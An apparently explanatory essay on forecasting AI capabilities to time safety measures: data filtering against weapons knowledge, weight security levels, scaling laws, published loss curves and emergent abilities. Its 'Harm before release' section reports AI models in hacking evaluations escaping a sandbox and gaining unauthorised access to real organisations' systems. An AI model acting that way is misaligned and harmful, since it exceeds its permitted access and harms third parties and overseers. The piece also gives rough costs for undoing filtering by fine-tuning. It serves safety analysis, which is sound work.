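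In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models, one with the flagged documents and one without.

Both teams measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of facts that are closely related to weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. Random guessing scores 25%.

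| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium", with no parameter count |
| Subject removed | Biology relevant to weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Exam score, unfiltered | 43.0% | 33.7% |
| Exam score, filtered | 34.0% to 36.8%, depending on the filter | 30.8% |
| Share of the above-chance score removed | 35% to 50% | 33% |
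| Resistance to fine-tuning | Still below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Not tested |

Anthropic's headline figure of a 33% reduction is the drop as a share of what the model knew beyond guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The same calculation gives the range for O'Brien and colleagues. They also used a harder form of the exam, in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. On that version, filtering lowered scores from 36% to between 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give.

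Filtering did little harm to other abilities. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 44.9% and their filtered models scored between 43.2% and 44.8%. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss at the threshold they chose. A more aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the useful subjects closest to the ones they wanted to remove.

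These results are encouraging, but they come from weak models. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues got fewer than half the questions right, and the exam tests facts, not the ability to carry out a project. Filtered models can also still use information they are given in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. An assistant with a search tool could therefore look up some of the information that was filtered out of its training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work by the nonprofit that led it, points out that a developer running its own service can use this to its advantage by giving trusted users a database of sensitive papers and withholding it from everyone else.

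How well filtering survives fine-tuning depends on whether the attacker already has suitable documents to train on. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, but it is still a small amount of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, price one such run at about $50 of chip time and put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models still lagged noticeably at the end of the run, so the true cost may be somewhat higher, though still affordable. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining them is the main obstacle, since the WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions.

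The evidence so far suggests that as models get larger, those trained on filtered data fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size, rather than piecing together the missing knowledge from what remains. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed individual tokens about medicine, a stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both gaps grew with model size.

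Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in models that read protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size up to their largest models, which had 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then closed the gap for about $80 at most. The two teams' results conflict on whether larger models need relatively more or less retraining to recover. Frontier models are all far larger than these, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

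It would be safer for a data exclusion requirement to specify a measured drop in a small trial model's hazardous score than a minimum accuracy for the classifier. The developer would train this trial model before the main run. Chen and colleagues ranked their classifiers on documents written by a language model. When they added the top-ranked classifier as a second check on real training data, the hazardous score rose slightly, so a minimum accuracy requirement would have favoured the wrong filter.

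Developers must also decide which subjects to exclude from the training data. A developer could reasonably exclude hazardous biology documents without any forecast, because most customers will never miss them and the filter costs almost nothing. Excluding hacking is harder to justify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points to cybersecurity as a field where attack and defence use closely related skills, and much of that skill is also ordinary programming. A developer would need a strong reason, most obviously a forecast of serious danger, to make its model worse at programming. Filtering may not work at all for a model's tendencies, as opposed to its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, and suspect that filtering works on precise facts because only a few documents contain them.

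Some researchers want to postpone the decision whether to remove sensitive knowledge until after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describe training methods that store knowledge of a sensitive subject in particular parameters, which the developer can later remove. One training run could then produce a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for the public, whereas data filtering would require training a separate model for each. The developer still has to choose the method and the subjects before the run. It also has to protect the full version from theft, because that version contains the sensitive knowledge.

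### Securing the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account checks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
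| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority |

A company can change its password rules in a day and its software in a few months, but the higher security levels depend on things that take longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres, with level 5 as its target for 2028 or 2029. Its first version contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. If the standard requires a building or chip that the developer doesn't own, someone has to design, make and install it, and vetting staff also takes time.

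No single company can do all of this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of security level 5, and reaching it without losing productivity would take coordination between AI developers, cloud and data centre companies, and governments. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. The RAND report warned in 2024 that adequate security might need investment "starting today", well beyond what companies were on course to make.

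The deadline for security is therefore much earlier than the one for data. A developer can choose what data to exclude a few weeks before a run and still have time to filter it. To have security level 5 in place for a run in 2029, it has to start several generations of models earlier, before anyone has planned that run. This requires a longer-range forecast than one of the next model's benchmark scores, but the forecast can be much rougher. A developer that expects one of its models to be worth a state's best efforts to steal by the end of the decade has enough reason to start building, whichever model that turns out to be. It needs a more precise forecast only to choose the security level for a particular run.

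The techniques and know-how behind a model need protecting before its weights exist, because a thief could use them to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to cover this knowledge. It is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. Securing the data centre on the first day of training would be too late to prevent earlier leaks.

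### Harm before release

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that AI models had caused harm during testing. OpenAI (2026) reported that models in a test of hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed the access. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported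 that a British safety evaluation had also found agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised actions online.

A requirement that takes effect at release would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype. A developer has to contain a model from the first time it gives the model tools and a task, which is often during the test meant to show how dangerous the model is. Such tests also tend to run without the usual safeguards, because the testers want to see everything the model can do. So the developer has to decide how strong to make the containment before the test can show how strong it needs to be.

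Of the two companies' cases, only OpenAI's suggests that a capability forecast could have helped. Anthropic's test environments had a working internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, and the models had been told there was none. The missing requirement was to check the connection before each test and watch the logs while it ran. An engineer could have written that requirement years earlier without knowing anything about the models. OpenAI's environment did restrict access, but the models found an unknown weakness in it. The barrier would have held against a less able model, so a good forecast of hacking ability could have changed the design, although a developer could also have assumed from the start that any single barrier will fail.

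Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest of the three carried on. Anthropic doesn't read much into three uncontrolled cases. The newest model had also already broken into a real system by the time it stopped, so this kind of good behaviour, though welcome, can't replace a barrier.

People also need to know when to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on call investigated and decided that the evaluation could continue. They would not have had to make that judgment under a rule written in advance, for example that any unexplained movement through the network ends the test, though such a rule would cause some false alarms. After the incident, OpenAI shut down the prototype and cut off researchers'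 access to it. A developer could have this sort of limit on internal use ready before the first checkpoint.

### Applying the same rules to every large run

A developer or regulator could skip forecasting and impose all of these measures on every large run. This seems right for basic containment. Checking that a test environment is sealed costs little compared with training a frontier model, and both companies' incidents show what can happen without that check. Stronger containment is more burdensome. OpenAI says the stricter controls it adopted afterwards came "at the cost of research velocity".

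Excluding weapons-related biology from every large run would also be practical, judging by the experiments. Filtering adds less than 1% to the computing required, and little useful science is lost if the filter is good. The drawbacks could grow, though, as developers run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with plenty of computing power and limited data, the best quality filter for a language model can be no filter at all. That result concerns poor writing, not dangerous facts, but it suggests that large runs get some value even from data developers would once have thrown away. Extending the rule to hacking would have far greater drawbacks, for the reasons above.

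A universal rule also needs someone to check compliance, and developers publish little about their data. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and that outsiders couldn't tell how much filtering they did.

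Security is the area where a universal rule would be most burdensome. Current best practice doesn't reach security level 5, so requiring it for every large run would stop all such runs until the necessary buildings and hardware were ready. Some people would welcome a pause of that length. Anyone who wouldn't must accept a lower level for some runs and needs a way to decide which ones.

Any such rule also has to define "large". If it covers training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, it relies on a capability forecast that predicts danger from computing power alone. It will cover a large model that turns out to be harmless and miss a smaller one that better training methods have made dangerous. Lowering the threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but it also extends the most expensive requirements to developers whose models may never need them.

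## Predicting pretraining loss from planned compute

A developer can do better than a threshold on computing power, because it knows its training recipe and can test it on small models with little compute. These tests let it predict the full-sized model's pretraining loss. Developers have more experience with this forecast than with any other about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Fitting a curve to small models

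The developer first decides on the architecture, the mix of data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the rules for adjusting settings as the model grows. It then trains a series of small models and measures each one's loss on the same held-out text. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve that flattens as the models get bigger. The developer fits a scaling law to this curve and uses it to predict the loss at the size of the planned run. Careful developers leave the largest of these small models out of the fit and use them to check the scaling law.

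Researchers have often misjudged how to divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for extra data. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. By then, several companies had trained very large models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement between the two teams to choices that matter mostly in small models, such as which parameters to count.

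In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the trouble to poor tuning. Before a run, engineers choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as how far each update moves the model's parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a law at all, and 16 still gave too much noise. With 64 the curve appeared but extrapolated badly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law.

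Small models are much harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning can therefore bias the forecast as well as make it noisier. If the small models fall further short of their best loss than the large ones do, the fitted curve is too steep and the predicted loss for the big run is too low. For safety planning, it is better to predict too low a loss than too high a one, because the developer would prepare for a stronger model than it gets.

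Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even with good tuning, and they trust small experiments more for choosing between designs than for predicting the loss itself. But a frontier developer has to run many such experiments anyway, so the forecast adds little to the cost of developing a model. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of that cost.

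### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the large model the team then built:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text every time. The term with $A$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for limited data.

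The 2022 paper gives $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly. Model and data each grow by a factor of √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

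$$1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 \approx 1.86$$

Ten times the compute lowers the perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.5. This drop is small because most of the loss is the floor $E$, which no amount of compute can reduce. The extra compute removes nearly 30% of the loss above the floor.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recovered the data from the paper's charts and refitted the formula, getting $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The DeepMind team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Here are the two sets of constants side by side, using the correction's unrounded values and again splitting extra compute evenly.

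| | Floor, $E$ | Chinchilla's compute | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 constants | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.78 |
| Epoch AI's correction | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.86 |

The two predictions differ by less than 0.04 at Chinchilla's size, and the gap more than doubles by the last column. The 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.86 at ten times Chinchilla's compute, but with the corrected constants, a developer needs about 800 times Chinchilla's compute to reach that loss. A fit can be accurate near the data and still be badly wrong at the scale a developer wants to know about.

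The 2022 paper's error bars were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error bars that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the paper's team probably did fewer than 500. Anyone writing a safety requirement for the top of the forecast range would have relied on a range that understated the uncertainty.

The mistake did little harm to Chinchilla, because the team had two other ways of choosing the model's size. Under the 2022 constants, the best model for its compute would have been much smaller, with roughly 30 to 40 billion parameters. The corrected constants give about 73 billion, close to what DeepMind built. A developer today would fit its own constants, since both of these sets describe one training recipe and one body of text.

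### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of a frontier model's loss. The team trained smaller models with the same methods, none of them using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $C$ is the compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the floor. This is a simpler relative of the Chinchilla formula, for a developer that has already decided how to split each budget between model and data. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which GPT-4 had not seen in training. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss.

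OpenAI also predicted part of a benchmark. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that produce a working program. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the team fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

$$-\operatorname{mean}(\ln \text{pass rate}) = k\,C^{-m}$$

where $k$ and $m$ are fitted constants. The average covers only a subset of the problems. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method struggles with any problem that the small models never solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its chart shows a close match for the third-easiest group. It reported that the predictions were also good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

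This is an impressive result for 2023, though the selection of problems matters because the hardest ones most resemble a new hazardous capability that small models lack entirely. The same report includes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The timing was also looser than a safety engineer would want. OpenAI registered the coding predictions internally before training ended, using only information from before the run, and published them together with the results.

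The report's discussion of forecasting ends with a plan to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs begin. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such predictions since, but it is still interested in loss. According to notes titled *GPT 4.5*, developers of that larger 2025 model said in a discussion that test loss was predictable and that the company's code was still their best held-out text. One of them joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds all of the company's code.

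In November 2026, OpenAI said it expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on its main test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This is a kind of capability forecast, but nobody could derive a safeguard from it or tell afterwards whether it had failed.

### Forecasting a run and forecasting a date

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a particular run with a known recipe. Outsiders usually have neither the recipe nor the compute, so they plot past models by date and extend the line. Its slope combines the effects of everything that changed over the period, including more chips, better architectures, and cleaner data. Researchers express improvements in the recipe as a *compute multiplier*. A recipe with a multiplier of three reaches the same loss on the same data with a third of the compute.

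A developer's forecast fails when the big run departs from the trend set by the small ones, for example because the developer changes the data partway through or a fault appears only at full size. An extrapolation over time fails when the pace of progress changes, even if each run is predictable.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much a forecast depends on spotting such a change. It uses the same method, but for capability scores instead of loss. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with one line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have drawn the steeper line, because the first reasoning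 models came out later that year.

Outsiders could try to estimate each run's compute and predict its loss with a scaling law, but their compute estimates can be far off. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations each, many of them far less. An outsider who assumes too much compute will think the recipe is less efficient than it is, and so will underestimate what a larger run could achieve with it.

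A developer also has to forecast by date for safeguards with long lead times, such as the highest security level. The small-model method works only once there is a training recipe to test, which may be just months before the run. For those safeguards, the developer has little advantage over an outsider beyond knowing its own past losses and chip orders.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

Frontier companies rarely published their loss before November 2026, so outsiders couldn't extrapolate it even crudely. OpenAI's chief scientist then released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to propose loss as a shared measure for safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. By 2026 OpenAI had reached a loss below 0.8, and according to overfeed.news, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

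The decline was not steady. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

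Someone who extended the first line in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by mid-November. The second line falls by about 0.12 over the same nine months. The error of about 0.10 is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This is not evidence against OpenAI's own forecasts, since each model may have performed exactly as forecast from its small trial runs.

The ratio of seven depends on how one fits the trend. METR now puts it at roughly four to ten across different fits, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a ratio of four would have made a forecast from the start of the year wrong.

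Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes a steep drop in loss for the last of these. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

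Companies' published losses don't show whose model predicts text better, partly because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 250. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model's loss is 1.00. If the other's uses longer tokens and needs only 200, its model's loss is 1.25, which looks much worse even though the models are equally good. Dividing the total error by the number of characters or bytes removes this problem.

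The test text is harder to standardise. Code is repetitive and follows strict rules, so it is easier to predict than ordinary prose. GPT-3.5's 0.99 on code and Chinchilla's 1.94 on a general mixture of text therefore don't mean that GPT-3.5 is twice as good. OpenAI tests on its own private code, so its models can't have memorised the answers from public web pages, but no other company can run the test unless OpenAI shares the code. Any company can test on public text, but that text may already be in some models' training data.

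A fair comparison would measure loss per character on newly written text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did something close to this for 19 models, adjusting for their tokenizers and using text that appeared after all of their training data had been collected. That was possible because the weights were public. For closed models, the companies would have to agree on a text and report their results.

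### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

A forecaster has to decide whether the steep line will continue, which depends on what caused it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an article in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, collects several concerns from people who suspect the measurement. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The company also acknowledges that its test text is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which the newsletter describes as possible but unlikely.

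The new tokenizer is a poor explanation for the drop, because the tokenizer changed in 2024, but it could have exaggerated the contrast. If it uses fewer tokens for the same code, later models would look worse per token than they were. This would hide some of the progress of 2024 and 2025 and make the first line too flat.

Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov checked this with open models by measuring their losses separately on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to Ivanov's main result. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI may have changed its data mix more than the makers of those 19 models did.

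Another problem is that general capability scores show no break in early 2026 to match the fall in loss. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which changes scores without changing loss. If they are right, the missing break doesn't show that the fall in loss was an artefact.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once and then trained successively larger models on chips it already had. The commenter doesn't insist that this is true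 but treats it as the default explanation.

OpenAI's figures fit this well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, so OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in 2025 when it used enough compute. Anthropic's curve fits too. Its loss kept falling before 2026, so it had less to catch up on, and its acceleration was milder.

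The explanation with the most serious consequences is that AI systems are speeding up the research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential access to the company. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also used Anthropic's internal capability index, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI's pretraining loss.

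Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better recipes and more compute, and AI assistance speeds up only the recipes, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better recipes require both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. By the same arithmetic, a sevenfold acceleration requires labour to speed up a hundred times or more, while Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. AI assistance alone is therefore unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's acceleration. It could easily explain part of it, and the ratio may look so large because OpenAI was recovering from a slow period.

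Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. That chart would help explain why loss fell. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI lowered its loss mostly by using more compute. If they lie well below it, the training recipe improved, and we would then need to find out who or what improved it.

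For now, the explanations imply very different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the pace should drop once it has used up the delayed improvements and the spare chips. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace could hold or increase, and OpenAI says another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the 0.68 to 0.70 range, at the old rate, but a little over five months at the new one. A secure data centre that takes two years to build would therefore be ready about a year early at the old rate and a year and a half late at the new one.

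## Predicting benchmark scores from loss and compute

To forecast whether its next model will pass a chemistry exam, a developer has to predict a benchmark score, either from the model's predicted loss or directly from its planned compute. A loss prediction alone may not be enough, even if it is accurate to two decimal places. Scores are harder to predict than loss because a score can stay near zero while the loss improves steadily, then climb quickly.

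Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each step right, $p$ | Loss per step, $-\ln p$ | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
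| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

If a task requires ten independent steps, each correct with probability $p$, the score is $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it half as much, from 0.8 to 0.95, lifts the score from 11% to 60%. If each step is a single token with loss $L$, the score is $e^{-10L}$, so its logarithm is linear in the loss. This is one reason to forecast the logarithm of a pass rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding test.

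*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, explains that a pass mark has a similar effect. Suppose a model's answers average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 60, so about 2% of its answers pass. If the average rises gradually to 70, about 98% pass, and most of that change happens while the average is close to 60.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

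*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. The four- and five-digit versions appeared only at 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

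A flat score can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. But GPT-3 had mostly been too small. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

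*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the best-known reply, argues that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A sum with one wrong digit scores zero under exact matching, so a model can get steadily better at arithmetic while still scoring zero. According to Quanta Magazine, when the researchers switched to metrics that reflect how many digits are correct, they found that larger models improved gradually. Small test sets can also hide an ability, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred problems.

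Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the finding could perhaps end the worry about larger models having unpredictable abilities. The two papers disagree less than his comment suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise gradual improvement. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the score stayed near chance. But they pointed out that the smooth loss didn't let them predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply, which forecasters need to know.

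*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in benchmark scores but not others. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clear example of a jump that remains, using a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. The problem is artificial, so it shows that real jumps are possible but not that they are common.

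Whether a jump appears can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many models of the same size trained on addition, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle longer sums than they had trained on and a group that mostly couldn't. Depending on the seeds, a chart of score against size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise. If frontier models behave like this, a developer that trains only one model at full size can't know in advance which group the model will fall into, and a forecast of the average score wouldn't describe either group.

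### What the metric argument is worth to a safety engineer

If the metric argument is right, a developer can often detect progress toward a dangerous ability by scoring models on each step of a hazardous task. These scores can rise long before a model completes the whole task. Without them, repeated zeros on a pass-or-fail test could reassure people until just before a model succeeds.

Even if a model's accuracy on each step improves smoothly, its success on the whole task can still rise suddenly. If one wrong step makes a pathogen protocol useless, the risk to the public comes from models that get every step right, so the pass rate matters most. A developer that forecasts per-step accuracy therefore has to convert it into a pass rate, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will get each of ten steps right with probability 0.90, give or take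 0.03. The chance of completing the task then lies anywhere between 25% and 48%. On a hundred-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 0.96 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from 2% to 37%.

The right metric also depends on the user. A trained biologist may be able to fix the one step in ten that the model gets wrong, and in that case a metric that gives partial credit better reflects the hazard. A beginner can't fix errors but may be able to try again. If the model succeeds 11% of the time, the attempts are independent and the beginner can recognise success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 69%. An ordinary benchmark score, which gives the model one attempt at each question, would understate that chance.

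### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice test scores can be hard to forecast, even though the model only has to choose between a few given answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how these scores become unpredictable despite being calculated from a predictable quantity.

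The usual way to score a multiple-choice question is to take the probability that the model gives each listed answer as a continuation of the question, ignoring all other continuations. These probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and the answer with the largest counts as the model's choice. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and three wrong answers 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct answer has half of the total, so the model scores a point. A larger model doubles the correct answer's probability to 0.04 but raises the first wrong answer's to 0.05. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it has improved on the measure that scaling laws predict.

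To measure how much this matters, the researchers tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the calculation also included the wrong answers, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

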